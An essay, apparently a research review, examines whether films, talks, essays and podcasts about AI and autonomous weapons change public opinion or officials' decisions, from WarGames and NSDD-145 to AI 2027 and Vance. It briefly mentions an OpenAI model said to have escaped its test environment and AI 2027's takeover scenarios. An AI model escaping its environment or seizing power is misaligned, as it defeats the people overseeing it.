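The campaign might have done better with a different message. In 2020, two political scientists in Germany compared it with the successful campaigns against blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines, and concluded that it had copied earlier campaigns too closely. They wanted the campaign to succeed, since one of them belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which had helped to found it.

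States banned blinding lasers under the CCW in 1995, before the weapons were in regular use. This is the closest precedent for what the campaign wanted, but public media had little to do with it. The Red Cross held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991, where doctors, lawyers and engineers discussed what the weapons would do to a soldier's eyes. It chose not to mobilise the public or shame governments. Human Rights Watch later drew more attention to the issue. The injury was also easy to explain, since everyone can imagine going blind. The United States at first opposed a ban, then adopted a national policy against the weapons and became one of the ban's main supporters. It also got the narrow wording it wanted, covering only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness.

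The landmine campaign was much more public. Campaigners had photographs of people who had lost limbs, figures from field hospitals, and the support of Princess Diana. They also challenged the military case for mines, with studies showing that mines had little effect on who won a conflict. When the CCW agreed only on weak restrictions, Canada invited willing states to negotiate outside it, where they could decide by a two-thirds vote if they couldn't reach consensus. Those states finished a treaty within 14 months.

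Autonomous weapons don't fit this model very well. They leave no characteristic wound, and a photograph can't show whether a person or a computer chose the target. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, so it is hard to say what a ban would cover. *Slaughterbots* made up for the lack of pictures by inventing a product and its victims. This made the danger easy to imagine, but the film couldn't provide the kind of evidence that hospitals had collected on mines.

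The two researchers thought that the name "killer robots" made the weapons sound futuristic, which allowed opponents to call the talks premature. They also worried about the argument that machines can't tell soldiers from civilians, because better technology might one day make it untrue. They recommended arguing that letting a machine decide who dies violates human dignity and, instead of a ban, asking for a duty to keep weapons under human control. They also wanted states to challenge the CCW's practice of deciding everything by consensus.

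The talks have since provided a rough test of this advice. Human control became central to the September 2026 text, though the campaign had started moving that way before the comparison appeared. The ethical argument had less success, since the deletions included references to ethics, whose loss Cuba regretted. The parties never voted on a mandate.

The futuristic name also looks less important now than it did in 2020. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza have made it hard to dismiss the subject as science fiction, yet Russia and the United States still refused a binding mandate. A better name in 2013 might have won over some undecided governments sooner, but it's hard to see how it would have changed Russia's position. The comparison with the two earlier campaigns can't show how much the name mattered, because both of those campaigns succeeded and the researchers didn't try to work out which differences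 mattered most.

They were much more positive about the campaign's role in getting the subject discussed. They reported that governments almost unanimously credited civil society with bringing autonomous weapons into the UN's arms control talks, and that states from the Global South regularly acknowledged the campaign's influence in official statements. This is good evidence of agenda-setting, because many governments with different positions agreed on it. But it concerns years of lobbying, briefing papers and side events. The subject had reached the UN by 2013, so *Slaughterbots* could only have helped to keep it there.

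The campaign may have waited too long to leave the CCW. Opponents of landmines and cluster munitions each left after one failed attempt, whereas opponents of killer robots stayed for two review cycles, partly because of the pandemic, according to World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*. They have now stayed for a third. Bode et al. (2023) argue that states could create legal rules outside the CCW if one or more governments took the lead. In 2020 no government seemed ready to lead a treaty process for autonomous weapons as Canada had for landmines, but the seven that proposed negotiations in 2026 are obvious candidates to do so.

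Singapore's objection would still apply, since Russia and the United States would probably stay out. But the landmine treaty was useful even without some major powers. China, India and Russia never took part in negotiating it, yet use and production of the mines fell almost everywhere, even in some countries that hadn't joined. However, Burkhalter notes that several members have recently withdrawn. Even a treaty that wins over the public and most governments may therefore not last once its members feel threatened.

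## Do stories about dangerous AI change people's views?

Delegates rarely say in public what changed their minds. Experiments test more directly whether a story can change minds, although most experiments on autonomous weapons vary only a phrase or a few sentences.

### The name "killer robots"

In May 2013, less than three weeks after the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched, Charli Carpenter had the polling company YouGov survey 1,000 American adults about autonomous weapons. According to *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013), an announcement from Carpenter's university, 55% opposed the weapons, including 39% who opposed them strongly, and nearly 20% weren't sure. Opponents worried about malfunctions, machines' lack of a conscience, and whether a machine could tell civilians from combatants. Supporters mostly wanted to protect troops.

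Opposition was highest among active-duty troops, at 73%. In *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (2013), Carpenter found this interesting because some critics of the campaign thought that only the military should make such decisions. But the figure is unreliable because fewer than 1% of American adults are on active duty, so a sample of 1,000 would normally include only a handful.

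The survey also included an experiment in which half the respondents got questions about autonomous weapons in dry military language and the other half got questions about "lethal robots" or "killer robots". Carpenter reported on Duck of Minerva that the wording made almost no difference to how people felt about the weapons or whether they supported a campaign to ban them. With 500 people in each group, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to six points, so the survey could have missed a small effect. A large effect is unlikely, which counts against the charge that campaigners were using the label to scare the public.

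Another possible reason for the result is that people who read "fully autonomous weapons" picture the Terminator anyway. If so, both versions of the question brought the film to mind, and comparing them couldn't show how much the film contributed to the 55%.

### Why science-fiction fans are more opposed

Carpenter and Kevin Young, a colleague at the University of Massachusetts, tried to measure the films' contribution more directly, and summarised the results on Good Authority. They asked 1,000 Americans which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. To test whether thinking about the films made people more opposed to autonomous weapons, half answered these questions before giving their views on the weapons, and half afterwards. The two groups' views did not differ significantly. The name "killer robots" again had no significant effect,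 but this may be a fuller analysis of the 2013 answers rather than a new test.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons than everyone else, and their opposition was even stronger if they were asked about the films first. This doesn't show that the films persuaded them, because they had chosen to watch those films. People who already worry about machines may enjoy stories about machines going wrong, and people who follow technology closely may both watch more science fiction and know more about how software fails. Either tendency would produce the same pattern even if no film had changed anyone's mind.

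The effect of question order is harder to dismiss, because participants were randomly assigned an order. It suggests that a reminder of the films affects committed fans differently from other people. However, Young and Carpenter found this only among the most devoted fans, who were a small part of the sample, and nobody watched anything during the experiment. These fans had absorbed the stories over many years, which is very different from a delegate seeing one short film at lunchtime.

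### Horowitz's challenge to the polls

In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, tested how public opposition would change when people heard the kind of arguments politicians would use. He asked some respondents a version of Carpenter's question and got a similar answer, with 48% opposed, 38% in favour and the rest unsure. He told others that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives, and opposition was lower among them. He concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violated the Martens Clause's standard of "public conscience".

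Carpenter replied on Duck of Minerva that people usually give the answers that leading questions suggest. Horowitz had tested arguments in favour of the weapons but hadn't told respondents that the weapons might malfunction or kill civilians, worries that people had raised unprompted in 2013. Carpenter also argued that conscience isn't the same as opinion. Some Americans will accept torture in a survey if the question assumes that a bomb is about to go off and that torture works, but this doesn't show that they have no moral objection to it.

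Horowitz answered that he had been measuring how opinion responds to arguments, not the public conscience. He rejected the charge of bias because some of his respondents had read that autonomous weapons were no more effective than other weapons. He had left out a version in which they were worse, since Carpenter had already shown that people opposed them without any prompting. He added that most people know little about the subject and that their answers to a pollster may not reflect a settled view.

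Despite the tone of their exchange, Carpenter and Horowitz had both found that more Americans opposed the weapons than supported them, and both accepted that arguments could change those numbers. Carpenter's objection is strongest on the law, because a fall in opposition after people hear one side's case is weak evidence about their conscience. But Horowitz's result matters more to a filmmaker. If a few sentences about protecting troops can win over some opponents, a government that wants the weapons can use that argument to counter a frightening film without disputing anything in it.

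### A drone that makes fewer mistakes

Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka of Charles University in Prague tested some of the campaign's arguments. For *Algorithmic Aversion?* (*Security Studies*, 2023), they gave 999 Americans a story about a UN-backed force fighting Boko Haram in Nigeria. The force's commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village, and can use either a drone with a remote human pilot or one that picks its own target. Respondents said which drone they preferred.

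Only 7% of respondents chose the autonomous drone over the piloted one when the story didn't include how often each mistook civilians for insurgents. The published odds ratios imply that this share rose to about 13% when respondents read that both drones carried the same risk, and to about 60% when the piloted drone was modestly riskier. Making the piloted drone much riskier had little further effect, so roughly a third of respondents still rejected the autonomous drone when it was far safer for civilians.

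In a separate survey, 300 people on average put the risk of hitting the wrong target at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Much of the initial opposition therefore seems to have come from an assumption that the autonomous drone would make more mistakes.

Some respondents read that officers would have to answer for any unlawful deaths. This made no detectable difference to their choice, though campaigners might have expected it to. But in another survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for civilians killed by an autonomous drone.

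A month later, the researchers asked 836 of the original respondents about human dignity, including whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. Those who cared more about dignity were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but many were willing to set this concern aside if that drone was less likely to hit civilians. This is only a correlation, because researchers can't randomly assign concern for dignity. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% thought being killed by either drone was the same in terms of dignity.

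In 2020, two political scientists in Germany advised the campaign to rely on arguments about human dignity instead of machines' mistakes. These results complicate that advice. The argument about mistakes seems to persuade more people now, but it will weaken if the technology improves. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka recommend using both arguments. *Slaughterbots* doesn't depend on either, since its drones seldom hit the wrong person and are frightening because a few people can use them to kill thousands. The experiment on the two drones didn't test that fear.

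### Fear of AI and support for military AI

Similar results have since come from other countries. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China for *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Some people's opposition is probably harder to change than these results suggest. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) found that moral conviction was common among Americans, although some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially whether the weapons would protect civilians.

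*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) raises a more awkward problem for people who make AI-risk media. It surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The autonomous system had the least support in every country, but average support for it fell below the middle of the seven-point scale only in the United Kingdom.

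Jungherr and colleagues found that people who see AI as dangerous were slightly more supportive of its military uses, even of the fully autonomous system, though the researchers had expected them to be more hostile. These people may think that their own army can't do without such a powerful technology. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a similar reaction in a Gallup poll, in which Americans opposed developing AI weapons by 48% to 39% but became more favourable if another country was working on them.

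The survey questioned people only once, so it can't show that making someone more afraid of AI would make them more supportive of military AI. But an audience frightened by a film won't necessarily want a ban. People who thought that machines should never make life-and-death decisions were more strongly opposed to the autonomous system. That belief is closer to the subject of *Immoral Code* than to the massacre in *Slaughterbots*.

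### *Gasland* and local fracking bans

Full-length works are harder to study than phrases. Few people will watch a whole documentary for a survey, and those who watch one at home have chosen to. Some of the most detailed evidence on a documentary's political effects concerns *Gasland* (2010), Josh Fox's film about fracking, the extraction of gas from rock by pumping in water, sand and chemicals under high pressure. The film's most famous scenes show people who live near gas wells setting fire to their tap water.

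Vasi, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *No Fracking Way!*, tracked 3,322 towns and cities in Pennsylvania, Ohio, New York and West Virginia daily for almost three years. Fox gave them a list of local screenings, and they took the dates of anti-fracking events from an activists' website. Their estimates imply that these events were about 45% more frequent within five miles of a screening in the two months after it. Over four months, the increase was about 19%, and they concluded that the effect didn't last much longer.

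Activists and sympathetic councillors organised some of the screenings, so a town that showed *Gasland* may have been heading for protests anyway. The researchers allowed for income, voting, nearby wells and other differences, and got a similar result when they compared matched towns with and without screenings. This makes the finding more credible, but it's hard to match towns on how determined their activists already were.

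Towns with more anti-fracking events were more likely to ban fracking. So were towns near a screening of the film, but this link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the events. They concluded that the film had contributed to bans indirectly, by encouraging people to organise. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the events they counted explain little of the link. Including them in the model reduced the estimated effect of a screening by only about a fifth, from 0.63 to 0.51.

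Nationally, online searches and newspaper coverage of fracking also increased after HBO broadcast *Gasland* in June 2010, and more than half of that month's newspaper articles on fracking mentioned the film. It had less effect on how newspapers framed the issue, since the word "water" became less common in their articles but more common on Twitter.

Vasi and colleagues acknowledge that *Gasland* was unusual, and that most of the hundreds of political documentaries released each year produce little discussion or activism. The film's supporters also had an easier task than campaigners in Geneva, because autonomous weapons can't be banned one town at a time. A town council can ban fracking without anyone else's agreement, and residents who fear for their water can go to its meetings.

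### Talks, articles and videos about AI risk

The evidence on recent AI-risk media is weaker, although some reported changes are large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a Harvard book talk that included a two-sided conversation. Respondents' median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if its development continues unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Afterwards, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority.

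The participants had chosen to attend a talk on the subject and already put the risk at even odds. The study had no comparison group, and a rise measured at the event may not last until the following week. It is good evidence that a live discussion can change an interested audience's views, but it provides little evidence of how the same people would have responded to being given only the book.

Short articles can produce similar answers. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, people read a three-minute explainer on superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% were more supportive of federal regulation. But people who have just read a warning can easily guess what answer the researcher hopes for, and this may have affected their responses.

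In another study, 500 American and Dutch residents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century. The researchers counted anyone whose estimate rose after an article or video as more aware of the risk. People may well give a different estimate of something so uncertain a few minutes later, so some would count as more aware even if the article or video had no effect.

Film may have less of an advantage over text than filmmakers assume. *Let's Get Reel* (2026), a study by international relations researchers, compared an AI-generated video with three written versions, one of them illustrated. The researchers expected the video to produce the strongest emotional response, but it didn't. A video made by a professional director might have produced a stronger response.

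The order of the argument may matter too. In July and August 2026, the message-testing firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who registered their reactions on dials. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, and ending with catastrophe. Engagious says this order worked with all the groups, but focus groups can't show whether anyone's views changed for longer than the session.

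Makers of online videos often have even less evidence of whether their work changes people's views. The YouTube channel AI in Context made a popular video about *AI 2027*, a published scenario about very rapid AI progress. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* reports that 97.3% of viewers' ratings were likes. That is a good sign that viewers enjoyed the video, but many of them may have already agreed with it.

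### Experiments with legislators and officials

Researchers know much less about officials than about the public. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) identifies only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, a survey of 690 local officials. Surveys like these don't show what persuaded officials to hold their views.

Some experimental evidence suggests that stories get legislators' attention. In one field experiment, researchers working with an AI policy organisation emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators. Some emails offered a story about AI, some offered expert information, and others simply introduced the organisation. Stories got about as much engagement as expert information, and both got more than the plain introduction. The experiment was more realistic than most surveys because it used real emails sent to legislators'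 inboxes. But opening a link is a sign of attention rather than belief, and an aide may have opened it.

The 1983 experiment on a television report about home health care did find a change in policymakers' beliefs. More recently, British MPs and members of the public took part in experiments about a future Russian invasion of Estonia. The researchers predicted that a nuclear threat would be more credible if an automated system controlled the launch, and found support for this in limited circumstances. So a short description of a machine's role can affect legislators' judgement, at least about whether a threat is credible, though the MPs weren't deciding whether anyone should build such a system.

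Results from the public probably apply best to legislators who know little about autonomous weapons, since they have to form a view quickly from whatever they have heard. They apply much less well to the delegates and military lawyers who work on the subject. At the Harvard talk, the people who already knew most about AI risk changed their estimates least. Specialists have also heard the arguments about troops and mistakes many times, and diplomats have to follow instructions whatever a film has made them think. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka warn that political elites and the military may have substantially different attitudes from the public.

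A film could still influence officials by changing what voters think, but governments' positions on autonomous weapons don't follow public opinion very closely. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* found that 54% of people in Great Britain and 52% in the United States opposed the weapons, yet both governments reportedly went on to resist binding rules in 2026. Brazil jointly proposed negotiations that year, although only 46% of people there had been opposed. Opinion and policy matched more closely in India, where half the public favoured the weapons and the government warned against stigmatising new technologies.

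## When has a film, book or podcast been traced to an official's decision?

Experiments rarely involve officials, so people who believe that films and books change policy usually point to individual cases, such as a president who signs an order after watching a thriller or a senator who issues a warning after hearing a talk. Some of these cases are supported by much better evidence than others. The best-documented one is more than forty years old and concerns computer hacking.

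### *WarGames* and the 1984 directive on computer security

On Saturday 4 June 1983, President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David, a day after it opened. In the film, a teenager breaks into the main computer of NORAD, the command that defends North America against air and missile attack. He thinks he has found a new game and nearly starts a nuclear war. The following Wednesday, Reagan met cabinet secretaries, advisers and sixteen members of Congress to discuss missiles and arms talks. He retold the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think".

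This account comes from Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyber warfare. Kaplan writes that Reagan's question set off fifteen months of memos, studies and meetings, which led to a confidential directive, NSDD-145, on 17 September 1984. It was the first presidential directive on computer security, and it noted that hostile intelligence agencies were already getting into American systems "extensively".

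Specialists had known about the danger long before Reagan asked. In April 1967 Willis Ware, head of computer science at the RAND Corporation, gave a paper warning that anyone with the right skills could break into a shared network and roam around it. The chief scientist of the Pentagon's new network, the forerunner of the internet, begged his superior not to burden the project with a security requirement. Around 1980 the screenwriters of *WarGames* asked Ware whether their plot was plausible. He told them that NORAD's computer was supposed to be closed to outside lines, but that some officers left a way in so they could work from home at weekends.

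Reagan therefore heard a specialist's old warning through the film, and apparently hadn't heard it from his own officials. The film reached him through a family friendship. Lawrence Lasker, one of the screenwriters, told MEL Magazine for *How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity Policies* that the Reagans used to come to his parents' dinner parties, and that he had arranged the screening with Nancy Reagan's office.

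Many people have retold this story, mostly relying on Kaplan. Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016) cites his book, as does New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*. MEL Magazine quotes it at length but also interviewed Mark Weinberg, then an assistant press secretary, who was at the screening. He remembered a sobering film about nuclear weapons and thought it had reinforced Reagan's wish to be rid of them. He said nothing about computer security. He also rejected the idea that films had influenced Reagan's policies on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union, saying Reagan had formed those views long before.

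Weinberg and Kaplan can both be right. Reagan had held opinions about nuclear weapons for decades but probably had none about computer security, so a film could influence him more easily on computer security. The officials who wrote the directive already had their own views. Vessey's staff had passed the president's question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had once worked at the National Security Agency (NSA) and who later led the drafting. Latham made the NSA responsible for securing the country's computers, which suggests that the question gave him a chance to promote a solution he already favoured.

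Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, objected to the decision because it gave a spy agency power over Americans' computers, and Congress passed his bill to take that power away. Kaplan writes that the subject then vanished from high-level politics for about a dozen years. By then senior officials had forgotten the directive or had never heard of it.

Congress also passed its first laws against hacking in these years. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committees had watched clips of *WarGames* at important hearings and treated it as a realistic picture of the threat. But a real break-in gave legislators a strong reason to act even without the film. In the summer of 1983 the FBI caught a group of young hackers from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of systems, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, and one of them testified to Congress that September. The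 film made the case easier to explain.

### *Mission: Impossible* and Biden's executive order

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Among other things, it required developers of the most powerful systems to share safety test results with the government. Fortune (2023) reported that *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* had "helped inspire" him to sign it. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes.

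The story comes from Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, who watched the film with Biden at Camp David. He told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about". Reed's account is first-hand evidence that Biden saw the film, but weak evidence that it changed Biden's mind, since the joke implies he was already worried.

The film is unlikely to have had a large effect, because the White House was already discussing AI's risks before it reached American cinemas in July 2023. In early May, the vice president met the heads of Google, Microsoft and other companies to discuss those risks, as O'Brien and Boak (2023) reported in *Kamala Harris is meeting with the chiefs of Google and Microsoft*. In June, Biden met technology experts in San Francisco, including Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology. According to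 Connecticut Public's *Takeaways from the roundtable with President Biden on artificial intelligence* (2023), Biden was already promising to make sure that AI systems were safe before their release.

In *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner quoted from the original Associated Press report and found that the film was a small detail in an account of months of work. Biden's cabinet and his science advisers had each discussed AI at two meetings, and a 30-minute session to finalise the order had run to 70 minutes. Reed also said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software clone a voice from a three-second recording. Drezner suspected that these fakes had affected Biden more than the film had, and that the film had mostly affected Reed.

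Other outlets then rewrote the anecdote. The AV Club wrote in its headline that Biden had "apparently" started to take AI seriously after the film. Drezner checked several of these articles and found that they added nothing to the Associated Press's reporting on the order. He had no obvious reason to play this case down, since he likes the idea that popular culture affects policy and has written a book about zombies and international relations.

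### *The AI Dilemma* and Senator Murphy's chemistry post

In January 2023, people working at AI companies phoned Tristan Harris and asked him to help warn the public. He and Aza Raskin, his co-founder at the Center for Humane Technology, interviewed about 100 people in the field and turned the results into a talk, *The AI Dilemma*. They gave it in New York, Washington and San Francisco, Harris said in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). The recorded version dates from 9 March. In the talk, they claimed that language models had silently taught themselves research-level chemistry.

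On 26 March Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, wrote on Twitter that ChatGPT "taught itself to do advanced chemistry". He said that nobody had programmed it to do this, and that it had "decided to teach itself" and then offered the knowledge to anyone who asked. His post ended, "Something is coming. We aren't ready."

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told him that every sentence was incorrect. She explained in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* (2023) that the system builds a statistical model of the text in its training data, which included plenty of chemistry, and that it does not decide to learn a subject. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, asked him not to spread misinformation. Emily Bender told Gizmodo that ChatGPT answered the public's chemistry questions because OpenAI had given it an interface for doing so.

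The researchers were right to object to "decided", which attributed a company's choices to a machine. Mitchell was too hard on the rest of Murphy's claim. OpenAI's staff hadn't written rules of chemistry into the model, and a senator could reasonably worry that a general chatbot had picked up a specialist skill. Murphy replied that the researchers were trying to "terminology shame" policymakers. He said he had been using shorthand and wasn't predicting that AI would go rogue, but worried that people would hand over too many human functions to it. Mitchell found the accusation strange, since many of Murphy's critics also wanted tighter regulation.

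Murphy named no source in these posts. Mitchell thought Murphy had "obviously seen something that really disturbed him", and *The AI Dilemma* is the most likely candidate. It had come out less than three weeks earlier, its makers had presented it in Washington, and it contained the same odd claim in much the same words. Two people can easily arrive at a true claim separately, but this one was wrong, so the match is stronger evidence of copying. Murphy could also have heard the claim from an aide or from someone who had heard the talk.

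If the talk was the source, it affected what Murphy paid attention to and how he framed it, including his choice of verb. It probably also changed what he believed, since Mitchell noted that he didn't usually comment on AI. The post didn't lead to a decision. More than two years later, Murphy accused the leading AI companies of committing a "fraud" on Americans and racing to build "job-killing" systems (Perrigo, 2025, *TIME100 AI 2025*). His interest had evidently lasted, but by then he had heard about AI from many other people.

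The Center for Humane Technology says on its *The AI Dilemma* page that the talk has 3.6 million views and informed policy discussions, including briefings to governors and their offices. It gives no example of a governor acting as a result. The talk's effect is harder to isolate because Harris kept meeting officials in person. He saw Biden in June and took part in the Senate's first AI Insight Forum that September, where Fox Business interviewed him for *Tech ethics expert warns AI race will 'end in tragedy'*.

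### Ian Hogarth's essay and his government job

In April 2023, the British technology investor Ian Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times called *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. He argued that a few companies were racing to build systems they didn't understand, with little democratic oversight. The UK government (2023) announced on 18 June that he would chair its new Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million for research into AI safety. He would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to UKTN's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair AI taskforce* (2023).

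The essay could have influenced only the choice of Hogarth as chair, because ministers had already announced the taskforce in March. IBTimes UK's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to oversee AI research* also shows that the taskforce existed before it had a chair.

The essay may well have helped Hogarth get the job, since he went from warning about the race to running a government response to it in about nine weeks. But he was a plausible candidate anyway. Tech Monitor (2023) noted that he had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018, held a visiting post at University College London and had founded a start-up and an investment firm. The government had modelled the taskforce on the one that bought Covid vaccines, which a venture capitalist had led. Someone in Downing Street might have considered him before reading the essay. To settle the question, a researcher would need to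 find out when his name first came up and who suggested it.

The government also didn't adopt the essay's most ambitious idea, confining the most dangerous research to a secure, isolated facility. It hired him to build a team that could assess AI systems. He had to sell personal holdings in AI companies to take the job.

Even an essay that persuades no one can work this way, by showing officials who has thought about a subject and can explain it. David Sacks is a similar case from the other side of the argument. He co-hosted *All-In*, a podcast by venture capitalists who supported Donald Trump, and later became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, as Goldman (2025) recounts in *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan*. Political support and personal contacts probably mattered more to his appointment than anything he said about AI on the podcast.

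### Vice President Vance reads *AI 2027*

In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon produce systems far more capable than people. Its two endings are human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for a podcast released on 15 May, titled *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat 2025).

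That weekend Douthat recorded another episode in Rome with Vice President JD Vance, who had come for Pope Leo XIV's inaugural Mass (Catholic World Report, 2025). Vance said that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". He hadn't listened to the podcast. He didn't give the paper's title, but he almost certainly meant *AI 2027*, the subject of Kokotajlo's interview. He is a counterexample to the common assumption among makers of films and podcasts that busy officials won't read anything long.

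Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and get ahead. People who work on AI safety disagreed about his answer. Some thought that getting a vice president to consider a pause at all was a remarkable result for any piece of writing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #117*, listed the news under the advice "Write That Essay" and believed Vance was really thinking about the subject. Others complained that Vance had taken the scenario as a warning about losing to China. Rivalry with China is a large part of the plot, but American officials had worried about it for years, so his answer doesn't show that he got this worry from Kokotajlo.

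Vance's own words are excellent evidence of exposure and some evidence of attention. They contain no sign that he changed his mind, and his later statements suggest he didn't. In September 2026 he spoke of a "spiritual dark energy" around AI on another podcast (Lotz, 2026, *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*), which suggests some unease. But two weeks later he rejected calls to slow AI down and described AI companies' requests for regulation as a "Trojan horse" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*).

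Supporters still cite Vance as proof of the scenario's reach. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a sequel called *AI 2040*, describe the original as "read by millions, including US Vice President Vance". That is accurate, but the sequel proposes a verified deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040, which is very far from Vance's position.

### A clip from *The Matrix*, and generals who mention Terminators

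On 25 June 2025 a House committee on competition with China held a hearing on AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, used a clip from *The Matrix*, in which machines have enslaved humanity, to present a bill he was working on. His AGI Safety Act would require artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most tasks, to be aligned with human values and to follow the laws that apply to humans.

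The film was 26 years old, so it can't explain why Krishnamoorthi acted in 2025 rather than earlier. Recent progress in AI can, and so can the arguments of people who work on it, such as the Anthropic co-founder who testified that day. Krishnamoorthi or his staff presumably chose the clip once they knew what he wanted to say. It may have helped him hold the room's attention, but that would be an effect on his audience, not on his decision to write a bill.

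American defence officials have used *The Terminator* in the same way. Reynolds (2023), in *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, calls such references "rhetorical repertoires", familiar images that officials use to explain what is at stake. In 2016 General Paul Selva spoke of a "Terminator conundrum" when he asked how anyone would know what was in an armed machine's mind. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" that make faster decisions.

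Selva raised an ethical problem, while Work worried about falling behind. Reynolds thinks such references may do harm by drawing attention away from less dramatic uses of military AI, such as sorting data and choosing targets.

### *War Room* and the 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, attacked the provision on his daily podcast, *War Room*, as a gift to technology companies, and his allies lobbied Republican senators against it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision from the bill.

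The size of the majority for removing the moratorium overstates the podcast's influence. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor in the Senate, voted to remove it, as did other Republicans who had been willing to accept it a day earlier. They had not all changed their minds. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had abandoned a five-year compromise she had agreed with Cruz, after which supporters no longer expected to win and had little reason to go on record. Blackburn's decision is therefore a better test of whether *War Room* mattered than the final vote.

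Blackburn said the compromise could let big technology companies go on exploiting children, creative artists and conservatives. Bannon's listeners would have agreed, and calls from them may have affected the timing. But Blackburn also had reasons to oppose the moratorium that were unrelated to the podcast. She had worked on children's safety online for years, and her state, Tennessee, had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices.

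Many others also opposed it, and state officials would have fought to keep their own powers regardless of what Bannon broadcast. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had signed a letter against it, and 17 Republican governors sent another in the last week of June. The Governor of California (2025), a Democrat, had objected to curbs on state AI laws two weeks before the vote.

*War Room* still differs from the other cases because Bannon needed senators to believe that Republican voters would be angry, not that AI was dangerous. A podcast with a loyal audience is well suited to that. The vote alone doesn't show that the podcast had this effect. Better evidence would be a record of calls to Blackburn's office, or an aide's account of what changed on the last evening. Sacks also had a popular podcast, as well as a job in the White House, but the moratorium he favoured was defeated.

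### New concerns rarely came with decisions

Murphy's post is the best recent example of an official who seems to have acquired a new concern, but at the time it led only to an argument on Twitter. Biden's order was a major decision, but he was already concerned and his staff had been working on the subject for months. *War Room* may have had more effect, though it too strengthened an existing objection. Hogarth's essay probably influenced who got a job, while *The Matrix* was only an illustration. Vance read a warning but didn't change his position.

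*WarGames* is the exception, since the president's concern was new and a directive followed. This depended on several unusual circumstances. The screenwriter knew the Reagans, and the president was a former actor who liked to talk about films. He could order the government to look into his question, whereas an ordinary member of Congress who asked it might have received only a letter in reply. The general he asked could get an expert answer within a week, and the answer was that the film was right.

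### The films that presidents forgot

People who collect cases like these start with a success and work backwards, which makes media look more influential than they are. Weinberg recalled that the Reagans showed films at Camp David on Friday and Saturday nights. If they were there on only half the weekends of an eight-year presidency, they showed about 400 films. Policy historians discuss two or three of them. Few people write about a film that a president watched and never mentioned again, so the famous cases don't show how often a screening affects a decision.

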